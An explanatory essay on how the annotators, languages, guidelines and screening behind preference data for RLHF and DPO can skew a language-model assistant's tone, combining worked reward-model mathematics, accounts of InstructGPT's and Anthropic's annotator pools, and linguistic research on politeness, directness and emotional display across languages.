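# Cultural and linguistic skew in the preference data used to align language models

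## How preference comparisons set an assistant's tone

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which work in dozens of languages, start as base models. A base model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can imitate almost any style of writing. A later, much smaller round of training turns it into an assistant. In that round, developers show people called annotators several answers to the same request and ask which is better. These choices make up the preference data.

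Much of the preference data that developers have described is in English and comes from small, narrow groups of annotators following one company's instructions, while the resulting assistants serve many more people, almost everywhere. Skew here means a systematic difference between the people, languages or answers in the preference data and those the assistant serves. The worry is that one group's habits of politeness, directness and emotional expression will become the assistant's default tone in English, and then in other languages too.

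### From a comparison to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of the procedure, describing how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers, and the researchers trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate these to produce a starting model. The researchers then collected prompts, most of them typed by OpenAI's customers, generated four to nine candidate answers to each, and had a contractor rank them. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons than prompts. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one person each.

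The next step turns these choices into a score. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward, and training adjusts it until the answers that annotators chose score higher than the ones they rejected. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

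Here r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between them, r₁ − r₂. A gap of 0 means that annotators split evenly, a gap of 1 means that 73% of them prefer answer 1, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers answer 1. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predicted percentages, because they depend only on the gap.

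In the last step the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Without any restraint it would go to an extreme. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the case of two answers of which 51% of annotators prefer the first. An assistant that simply maximises reward will give the first answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best solution to this penalised problem has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as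 the basis of their own method:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The term π₀(y) is the probability of answer y under the starting model, π*(y) is its probability after training, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative of the penalised objective to zero for each answer and obtains log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Before rescaling, training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller β makes this growth steeper. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02.

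Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It targets the same optimum as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods match only under certain conditions. With AI-generated feedback, another language model, often working from a written rubric, replaces the annotator, and the later steps stay the same.

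### Why tone comes along with content

An annotator chooses between whole answers. Suppose a user asks when a tax return is due. One answer gives only the date, while the other adds some sympathy about the paperwork and wishes the user luck. An annotator who picks the second endorses both its content and its manner, but the record shows only that it won. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes an attempt to separate these features afterwards, using a language model to infer which ones led to each choice along five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Ordinary reward models are trained without this breakdown, so a feature that often appears in winning answers can raise the score even if nobody meant to reward it.

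How much tone sways annotators seems to depend on the dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that annotators favoured the more polite answer in MultiPref, which pools expert and non-expert votes, and in PRISM, which centres on value-laden topics. Voters in a public "arena", where visitors compare chatbots, showed no such preference. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports almost no correlation between an answer being chosen and its positive sentiment (about 0.02) or markers of politeness (about −0.01). This is evidence that annotators do not always reward courtesy, but weaker evidence that they are indifferent to it, because the correlation over a whole dataset would also be near zero if half the annotators liked a feature and half disliked it. The same analysis found that features that look weak in isolation still helped in combination to predict choices.

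Tone here means how an answer is phrased, including its politeness, directness, warmth and formality. The two tax answers differ only in tone. Values are what an answer endorses. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared the answers of several open models to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. They found that every tuning procedure they examined brought the models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. This finding is about values, since an assistant could state a typically American opinion bluntly or delicately. Cultural knowledge is what the assistant knows about how people live and speak. OpenAI's written instructions for judging InstructGPT's answers reminded annotators that "football" should not mean American football. An assistant that gets this wrong for a user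 in Lagos has made a factual mistake, even if its tone is acceptable. A single comparison can involve tone, values and cultural knowledge, which is partly why it is easy to cite a study of one as evidence about another.

### A majority of 62% becomes a uniform manner

Suppose, with invented numbers, that group A supplies 80% of the comparisons and prefers the warmer of the two correct tax answers 70% of the time. Group B supplies the other 20% and prefers the warmer answer 30% of the time. In the pooled data, the warmer answer wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The reward gap that fits this rate is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. If the developer had asked only group B, the gap would have been about −0.85, in favour of the plainer answer.

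With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the warmer answer by exp(0.49/0.1), or about 134. If the starting model gave each answer half the time, the trained assistant gives the warmer one more than 99% of the time, to members of both groups.

| Comparisons come from | Warmer answer wins | Reward gap | Share of warmer answers after training (even start, β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 70% | 0.85 | 99.98% |
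| 80% A, 20% B | 62% | 0.49 | 99.3% |
| 60% A, 40% B | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| Group B only | 30% | −0.85 | 0.02% |

Taking a fifth of the comparisons from group B hardly changes the result, because the exponential almost removes the effect of the difference between 70% and 62%. The result doesn't quite match group A's preferences either, since group A chose the plainer answer three times in ten and that answer has now almost disappeared.

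The pattern is general. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, for two answers, the optimum raises each answer's share of annotator preferences to the power 1/β. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which gives a power between 10 and 100. Even at a power of 10, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. An assistant that initially favoured neither answer would reproduce the example's 62/38 split only at β = 1. Slocum and colleagues note that exaggerating the majority can be useful where annotators differ through carelessness, because it removes noise, much as a vote does. That is a fair defence for questions of fact, but it is less convincing for tone, where the 38% may really want a plainer answer.

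The reward model cannot distinguish such people from careless ones because its input doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often each answer would beat the alternatives on average across the pool. This count measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. The pooled 62% would be the same if warmth mildly pleased group A and irritated group B.

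The figure of 134 is a theoretical limit, and a real assistant can fall short of it for several reasons. Developers can stop training before the model reaches the optimum, though Xiao and colleagues point out that this weakens the effect without changing the optimum itself. The result also depends on the starting model: if it gave the warmer answer only once in a hundred times, the same reward gap would raise that share to about 57%. Real candidate answers differ in many ways at once, so the reward for warmth competes with rewards for accuracy, length and layout. A skew in the reward model also doesn't always reach the assistant. Ryan and colleagues found that the reward model behind Starling, an open chat model, scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States on a set of opinionated questions, yet the bias did not seem to carry over to the assistant trained with it.

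Group membership stays hidden only as long as the two groups' prompts look alike. If group B writes in another language, the prompt shows which group it came from, and a reward model could in principle learn to score warmth differently in that language, though it would need enough comparisons in it.

### Four places where skew can enter

The example varied only the people. Skew can also enter at three other points in the procedure, and correcting one leaves the others unchanged.

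An annotator can only choose among the answers on the screen. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidates hardly ever produces the religious reply, the dataset will contain no comparison that could show the demand for it, however many religious annotators the developer recruits. Similarly, if every candidate is effusive, annotators cannot choose a reserved one. The formula for the optimum implies the same limit, because training multiplies starting probabilities and an answer that starts at zero therefore stays at zero.

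Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model follows the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators', because the researchers wrote the annotation guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They also give perhaps the clearest early example of an instruction that shaped tone. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced an answer that began with a statement that the result could not be predicted accurately, went through the factors involved, and only at the end included the possibility that the pumpkin would be obliterated. The researchers suspected, but did not test, that this hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility". If they were right, annotators of any nationality who followed the same guideline could have produced the same evasive manner. The instructions for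 the final evaluations told annotators in doubt to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which may have favored the tone of customer service.

Instructions can also direct annotators' attention away from style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset whose annotators were told to concentrate on substance and gave written reasons for their choices. Only 5.9% of those reasons mentioned stylistic factors, which included politeness and empathy. People do not always report what influenced their choices, so the true effect of style may well be larger.

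Language is a separate issue from nationality, because a person from Manila or Dhaka who judges English answers applies norms for English, or what they take the developer's norms for English to be. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. Annotators were generally supposed to skip non-English items they lacked the expertise to judge, but they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions. Translation can preserve the facts of an answer but lose its register. French speakers choose between *tu* and *vous* each time they address someone, while English has only "you", so a comparison made in English, or through English translation, cannot show which one the annotator would have wanted.

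An assistant's tone also depends on who judges the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues describe their result as alignment to a "specific human reference group", mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and say that this group does not represent everyone who will use the models. The judge can also be another model. Of the four main chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human comparisons. The other three used feedback from GPT-4, so whatever preferences about tone GPT-4 had acquired from its training could pass into models built by other developers.

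## Who the annotators are and which languages they judge in

OpenAI surveyed the contractors who judged InstructGPT's answers, and 19 of about 40 replied. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of respondents gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, with 5% from each of seven other countries, including Albania, Brazil and Zimbabwe. These percentages are consistent with 18 answers, from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and seven people from elsewhere. The nationality of more than half the pool is therefore unknown, and Americans could have made up anywhere from about 8% of it, if none of the others was American, to more than 60%, if all of them were.

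*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, had a similar mix of annotators. OpenAI hired and trained them itself instead of using a public crowdsourcing site. According to the project's paper, an optional survey found them "more likely to be White and American", although 30% were Filipino.

Anthropic recruited differently for its helpful-and-harmless data, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It invited US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and hired freelancers through Upwork. MTurk workers supplied about 80% of the data. When the researchers decided whom to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data so far. The final dataset held some 162,000 comparisons, so if that concentration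 had lasted, those 20 would have made about 6,500 each on average.

These workers also wrote the prompts. Each started a conversation on a subject of their choice, picked one of two answers at every turn and continued from there. A small group, mostly in one country, therefore decided both what the assistant was asked and which replies were preferred. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. This may have removed many pairs that differed only in style.

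More recent work doesn't always record who the annotators were. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used MTurk workers without collecting their details. It instead gives 2018 estimates that 75% of all MTurk workers were from the United States and 16% from India. These marketplace-wide figures are a poor guide to one dataset if 20 people can produce most of it. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, doesn't hire annotators.

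| Data | Annotators | Countries | Recruitment and screening | English share | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | OpenAI's own hires | Many Americans, 30% Filipino | Direct hiring and training | – | Anyone who skipped the survey |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% of survey replies | Upwork and the data company Scale AI; tests of agreement with researchers | 96%, perhaps over 99% | Nationality of more than half the pool |
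| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, 2022 | About 20 made most of the early data | US for MTurk workers | MTurk and Upwork; spot checks of writing | – | A systematic test of workers abroad |
| *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, 2025 | MTurk workers | Not recorded | MTurk | – | Annotators' own demographics |
| Chatbot Arena release, 2025 | Site visitors | Open to anyone online | Visitors take part by choice | About 52% | Voters' backgrounds |

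A dash means that the description of the annotators gives no figure.

The phrase "American annotators" fits Anthropic's main pool, at least by residence, but it describes InstructGPT's poorly, because Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans among its survey respondents. Developers have since replaced the models trained on these pools' judgments many times and may have changed whom they hire. These figures therefore help explain the first assistants but are weak evidence about who judges answers for assistants in 2026.

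### How a mixed pool comes to judge by one standard

A pool of annotators from ten countries can still produce fairly uniform judgements, because the way annotators are selected and the way they are guided and monitored can each narrow the range. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture and values human feedback carries, treats selection separately from guidance and monitoring.

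OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators by testing a larger group of candidates. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers measured how often these judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average score of 6 for the writing. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so to give the team some breadth, it also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech for.

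Testing whether candidate annotators agree with researchers could also select for a preference in tone, as an example with invented numbers shows. The test has 40 pairs of answers. In 28 of them one answer is clearly better, and every candidate agrees with the researchers 85% of the time. The other 12 pairs differ only in warmth, and the researchers always prefer the warmer answer. Candidates from group A choose it 70% of the time and candidates from group B 30% of the time. With a pass mark of 30 out of 40, about 86% of group A pass and only 20% of group B. If the candidates are split evenly between the groups, 81% of those who pass are from group A, even though both groups are equally good at spotting the better answer and nobody set out to select for warmth.

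OpenAI's test covered sensitive content and overall quality, and its effect on tone is unknown. Other researchers have screened annotators more strictly. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a qualifying round open only to workers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. One author's ratings of 17 items were treated as the correct answers, and anyone who differed from them by more than one point failed. Fifty-six people passed.

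Screening may not have been the main source of the annotators' agreement. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same vendors without a screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened annotators. If screening had been the main source, the screened group should have agreed more often. The comparison is loose because the nationalities of the unscreened group are unknown and the two groups may not have judged the same material, but it suggests that much of the agreement came from something both groups shared, such as the vendors, the task or the instructions.

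A second test gave a similar result. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those included, so annotators within this pool were largely interchangeable. But the groups were not divided by country, and everyone in them had passed the same tests, so the small gap doesn't show that the reward model would predict the choices of people outside the pool equally well.

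Written guidelines may matter more than how annotators are selected. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could rank the same two answers in opposite orders without having changed their mind. Annotators also had to mark any answer that was inappropriate for a customer assistant, so they applied a customer service standard to every answer.

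Anthropic, by contrast, drew most of its workers from one country and largely left them to decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of careful checking. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's projects. Detailed guidelines may explain the difference by giving workers a common standard, but the tasks also differed, and pairs of similar answers are harder to agree on.

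An American standard could have reached Anthropic's assistant through the workers' own habits, and InstructGPT mainly through the instructions of OpenAI's researchers in the United States. Hiring more widely would therefore do much to change the standard only in Anthropic's case.

Anthropic tried workers from other countries and judged their data "considerably lower" in quality, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It assessed workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. This seems a reasonable way to find thoughtful people, but it could also favour those most comfortable with written American English, and people less comfortable with it can still have clear preferences about tone.

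Developers can also screen the judgements themselves. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, built a reward model for 72 languages partly from human preference votes, including votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 wrote an English scoring rubric for any dataset that lacked one. GPT-OSS-120B then judged every item three times: with instructions and reasoning in English, with only the instructions in the item's own language, and with both in that language. The researchers kept an item only if all three verdicts were correct. For a preference vote, "correct" presumably means that the model made the same choice as the person. This filter is effective at removing careless votes, but it would also remove votes that reflect a sincere liking for a tone the model doesn't favour. A reward model can therefore cover many languages and still apply a fairly narrow standard.

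### English as the working language

InstructGPT's annotators worked almost entirely in English. An automatic classifier labelled 96% of the roughly 110,000 items as English, but Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. They list 36 other languages, including Spanish and Tibetan. If 99% is right, those languages shared about 1,100 items, or about 30 each on average. The list doesn't include Tagalog or Bengali, the most widely spoken languages of the Philippines and Bangladesh. Annotators from those countries, the two largest national groups in the survey, therefore had practically no opportunity to record how an assistant should sound in those languages.

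The customers who supplied most of the prompts were also an unusual group. For much of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that started with its own employees, which skewed it towards people those employees knew.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), which covers more than 1,600 language tasks, included an evaluation in which MTurk workers compared a model's answers with reference answers. The evaluation covered only English tasks because workers who spoke other languages were hard to find. Reward models are often limited to one language too. Anugraha and colleagues compare theirs with 17 earlier systems for scoring answers, 13 of which cover a single language.

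Chatbot Arena is the main exception among the datasets here. English appears to account for about 52% of its release of some 140,000 comparisons, followed by Polish, Russian and Chinese. That would leave around 67,000 comparisons in other languages, many times more than InstructGPT's data could have contained. However, its voters chose to visit a website for testing chatbots, so they are unlikely to be typical speakers of their languages. Each language's share depends on who happened to hear of the site and wanted to use it, and Polish ranks above Chinese despite having far fewer speakers.

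### Nationality, language and culture

Someone who votes on a Polish prompt can write Polish but may live in Kraków or Chicago. We can infer even less about someone who votes on an English prompt. Research on hate speech has examined this problem more closely than research on preference data. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages, then tried to locate the people who wrote the posts in the English, Arabic and Spanish ones. It found geographic skews that a count of languages would not show. The English posts came disproportionately from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the Arabic ones from Jordan. Chile and Spain were the main sources of the Spanish posts.

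The same word can also carry different force within one language. Tonneau and colleagues cite a short form of "Pakistani" that is a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. An annotator in Karachi and another in Bradford could disagree about whether the same English sentence is offensive without either being mistaken. The survey also found that English hate speech datasets systematically omit where their annotators come from. This doesn't show that people in the two cities would want different manners from an assistant, but English preference data raises the same difficulty.

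In InstructGPT's case, the survey recorded nationality and the classifier identified language, but nobody recorded culture, meaning the norms a person applied when choosing. A Bangladeshi graduate could have learned those norms at home, at university, in earlier jobs for foreign clients or from the guidelines. Nationality data cannot separate these influences. That would take an experiment that varies them one at a time. For example, Bangladeshi annotators could judge matched prompts in Bengali and English, with and without the guidelines, while Americans judged the English versions.

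### How much of the training data concerns any culture

Annotators can respond only to the prompts they see, and some of the data used after pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, contains few prompts about any particular culture. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere's research lab had a language model tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets. They counted an item as cultural if it involved customs, values, social behaviour or stereotypes, or contained a looser reference such as a local currency, but not just because it was in a particular language.

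Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in about 65% of their sample of pretraining text. The share was 12% in Dolci Instruct, a collection of instructions used to teach models to follow requests, and 18% in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. It was under 1% in OpenThoughts, which trains models to reason through problems. The researchers describe this narrowing as a funnel, though the decline isn't steady, since the share rises from 12% to 18%.

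The shift towards technical subjects explains less than half of the fall in cultural content. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci prompts that the researchers tagged but less than 0.1% of the pretraining sample, and mathematics problems rarely mention customs. Based on the researchers' figures for each subject, about 26% of Dolci's prompts would be cultural if it had the same mix of subjects as the pretraining sample. The same adjustment gives about 23% for UltraFeedback, so the preference data has slightly less cultural content than the instruction data on comparable subjects. Both figures remain far below 65%.

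How the researchers tagged the data probably explains some of the rest. They tagged the whole text of pretraining documents but only the prompts in later datasets, assuming that a cultural prompt will lead to a cultural answer. A long web page is much more likely to mention a festival or a local dish than a one-line request is. The pretraining sample also took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, which gives small languages much more weight than they have on the web.

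It may be fairer to compare these datasets with what people ask assistants in practice. Sahu and colleagues also tagged the users' side of real conversations in the ShareLM collection and found cultural content in 24%. By comparison, UltraFeedback's 18% seems modestly low, while Dolci's 12% is half the ShareLM figure. However, people who donate their conversations to ShareLM may not be typical users. Datasets that researchers built with multilingual communities have much higher shares, at 68% for Aya and 50% for PRISM.

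The tags are uncertain. To check them, three people per language tagged 100 prompts in each of six languages, with Chinese in both simplified and traditional scripts. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement on the cultural categories was low, ranging from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between the model and the human majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. People agreed much more about which place a prompt referred to, scoring above 0.7 in every case except Korean. Such disagreement can't explain the gap between 65% and under 1%, but the gap between 12% and 18% is less certain. All of the test prompts came from Aya, so the check doesn't show how well the tags work on web pages or mathematics problems.

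Adding languages to a dataset didn't solve the problem. As Sahu and colleagues added languages one by one, the number of places mentioned kept rising, but the overall share of cultural content levelled off. The places were unevenly spread even within a language. Among Spanish-language texts with cultural content and an identifiable location, 32% were about Spain and 13% were about Mexico, although Mexico has well over twice as many people as Spain.

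UltraFeedback differs more fundamentally from the other preference data described here because a language model judged its answers. A prompt about wedding gifts in Egypt may count towards its 18%, but the choice between two answers to that prompt records a model's preference rather than an Egyptian's, and adding more cultural prompts would not change that.

These percentages also describe topics, which are an imperfect guide to tone. Most of the cultural items involved facts or general references. The category closest to tone covers behaviour in particular situations, such as a request for help with a formal email to a manager in Korea. The instructions to the tagging model give a question about the symptoms of diabetes as an example with no cultural component. The symptoms are the same everywhere, but people may still disagree about how bluntly an assistant should list them and how much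 it should reassure the user.

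## What politeness, directness and emotional expression mean, and how they differ between languages

An assistant describing a disease shows directness in how bluntly it lists the symptoms, and emotional expression in how much it reassures the user. These can vary independently, so a blunt answer can still be warm. Politeness overlaps with both, but it concerns the regard that speakers show for each other's standing. Linguists have studied politeness and directness largely through requests, whereas the main ideas about emotional expression come from psychology.

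### Politeness as care for face

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the most influential theory of politeness in 1978 and expanded it in 1987. It is based on "face", a person's public self-image. Pizziconi, in *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, sets out the model before testing it on Japanese. Everyone has both negative face, the wish to act without being imposed on, and positive face, the wish for approval and appreciation. Many everyday acts threaten one or the other. For example, a request can limit the hearer's freedom, and a criticism withholds approval. On this theory, politeness is how speakers soften such face-threatening acts.

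A speaker with something unwelcome to say has several options. They can say it baldly. They can add positive politeness, by showing liking or common ground, or negative politeness, by hedging, apologising and leaving the hearer a way out. They can also hint, or say nothing. The greater the threat, the more caution the theory predicts, and Brown and Levinson express its weight as a sum:

W = D + P + R

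D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. The terms have no units, so the formula can only rank situations. Brown and Levinson held that people everywhere reason in this way and that cultures differ in the values they give the three terms.

### The objection from Japanese

Matsumoto (1988), in *Reexamination of the universality of face*, questioned whether these wants describe Japanese politeness at all. In one of her examples, a Japanese speaker can end the sentence "today is Saturday" with *da*, *desu* or *degozaimasu*, in rising order of formality, depending on who is listening. But naming the day threatens nobody's face, so the polite endings have nothing to soften. Matsumoto also pointed to the greeting *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which literally asks a new acquaintance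 to treat the speaker favourably. The request looks like an imposition but conveys deference.

Sachiko Ide, another Japanese linguist, generalised the objection. She distinguished volition, the strategic politeness that Brown and Levinson describe, from discernment (*wakimae* in Japanese), using the forms that the ranks and roles of the people involved require. In her view, discernment predominates in Japanese and volition in American English. Researchers on Chinese, Korean and other languages raised related doubts, and Haugh (2005) notes that the great majority of these critics considered negative face biased towards Anglo-American ideas of politeness.

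Pizziconi disputes much of the Japanese evidence. Speakers use the humble verb form in the greeting only for acts that don't harm the hearer's interests. A student can use it to offer a teacher the class's e-mail addresses, but it sounds wrong in an offer to write the teacher an essay. *Doozo* typically accompanies invitations and offers. Pizziconi therefore reads the greeting as a tribute to the hearer's standing, a form of positive politeness. She also shows that Japanese speakers soften criticism strategically without honorifics, for instance by turning "you are overexcited" into a negative question.

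This reply works better for the greeting than for "today is Saturday". Pizziconi accepts that Japanese speakers use polite forms when no threat is present, and she criticises attempts to save the theory by treating every remark to a superior as a threat. So the two face wants and the softening strategies remain valid, but politeness does not always soften a threat. Ide's contrast also needs care. *Rethinking discernment* objects that it has led researchers to classify East Asian cultures under discernment and Western ones under volition, which reproduces stereotypes. English also has obligatory forms, such as "Your Honour" in court.

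The distinction still matters for preference data. An annotator can judge whether a hedged criticism is better than a blunt one, but choosing between *da* and *desu* requires knowing the user's relationship to the assistant, which a short prompt may not show.

### Directness in requests

Tatton (2008), in *Could You, Perhaps, Pretty Please?*, gives five ways of getting someone to shut a window, from a bare order to a remark about the cold. Linguists sort such requests into three types. A direct request names the action openly, usually with an imperative. A conventionally indirect request uses a set formula such as "could you". A hint leaves the hearer to infer the request.

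A more indirect request is not always more polite. In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka (1987) asked native speakers of Hebrew and English to rate requests for indirectness and politeness. Hints scored highest for indirectness, at 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English, while conventional formulas such as "can you" scored only 3.0 and 2.7. Yet speakers of both languages rated the conventional formulas the most polite. Blum-Kulka explains that these formulas appear indirect but, unlike hints, do not make the hearer work out what the speaker wants.

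Americans considered hints more polite than Israelis did. Blum-Kulka connects this difference with the Israeli ideal of *dugri*, or straight talk, which people associate with sincerity and solidarity. Brown and Levinson had allowed for such cases, arguing that honest disapproval threatens face less where a norm of sincerity holds, which lowers R, their rating of how much an act imposes. Korean departs further from the English pattern because its speakers regard some direct requests, including plain statements of what they want, as polite.

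Languages also differ in how often people make direct requests. Tatton cites a study in which 70% of Persian speakers' requests were direct, compared with 12% of American English speakers'. Persian also has taarof, an elaborate ritual of offers and refusals, so directness in requests doesn't imply directness in everything. In Australian English about 90% of requests were indirect, but CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a summary from a language-research centre at the University of Minnesota, warns that this doesn't make Australians more polite than others. Whether direct wording sounds polite also depends on what it is used for. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) notes that a Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, where an English speaker would ask a question to avoid sounding rude.

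Much of the evidence on requests comes from written questionnaires that describe a scene and ask what the respondent would say. Tatton points out that people with time to think may write what they consider proper instead of what they would actually say. This is a smaller problem for research on assistants, since annotators also have time to think as they judge written text. A bigger problem is that assistants mostly answer, correct and refuse, and rarely make requests. Speakers of a language who ask for favours directly may not be as direct when telling a stranger he is wrong.

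### Showing an emotion and wanting one

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the term "display rules" in 1969 for learned norms about which emotions a person may show, to whom and how strongly. A shopkeeper who smiles at a rude customer is following a display rule. People follow these rules by exaggerating a feeling, toning it down, or covering it with another.

Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, distinguishes the emotions people feel from those they want to feel, which she calls ideal affect. Two people can be equally tense while one wants to feel calm and the other excited. In a 2006 study, Tsai and colleagues found that European American students valued excitement more than Hong Kong Chinese students did, and calm less.

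Display rules and ideal affect lead to different predictions about an assistant. Suppose a user mentions a promotion and the assistant replies with three exclamation marks. Display rules concern whether such enthusiasm is proper from a stranger or a piece of software. Ideal affect concerns whether the user wants to feel excited, and someone who prefers quiet satisfaction may dislike the reply even if it breaks no rule.

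There is less evidence on how people put emotion into words than on politeness, since much of the classic work on display rules concerns facial expressions. Hershcovich and colleagues say that the expression of emotion also varies between cultures in text. One study they cite compared the writing of English speakers of different ethnic identities who reported having depression, and found clear differences in features such as the ratio of positive to negative emotion. Neither a shared language nor a shared condition is therefore a reliable guide to how someone will express feelings in writing.

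### Where grammar forces a choice

In English, an assistant can avoid many choices about politeness that the grammar of some other languages forces it to make, often in the first sentence.

| Language | Meaning | Familiar or plain | More polite or formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | "you can" | *tu peux* | *vous pouvez* |
| German | "you can" | *du kannst* | *Sie können* |
| Korean | "I'm going" | *ga* | *gayo*, *gamnida* |
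| Japanese | "I'm going" | *iku* | *ikimasu*, *mairimasu* |

German speakers, like French speakers, choose between a familiar and a formal "you". Korean verb endings, known as speech levels, mark the speaker's relation to the listener even when the sentence doesn't mention the listener. Japanese does this too and adds a separate choice about the people mentioned. *Ikimasu* ("go") is formal towards the listener, while *mairimasu* also humbles the person who is going. Writers can sometimes avoid choosing, for example by putting the instructions in a French recipe in the infinitive, but this is hard to keep up through a conversation.

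An assistant has to pick a form, such as *tu* or *vous* in French, even if no annotator ever compared the alternatives. Its choice may then follow the usage in the text it learned from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model uses *vous* in 70% of its French answers and *tu* in the rest. If the reward model scores both versions equally, the formula for the optimum of RLHF multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the share of *vous* stays at 70%.

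A reward model that has never seen the two forms compared will not necessarily score them equally, however. An accidental gap of 0.1 in favour of *vous* would raise its share to about 86% with the penalty constant β at 0.1, and to 99.7% at InstructGPT's value of 0.02. At that lower value, an equal gap against *vous* would cut its share to about 1.5%. The assistant would then strongly favour one form of address even though no French speaker had chosen it.

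### Polite words on Wikipedia's talk pages

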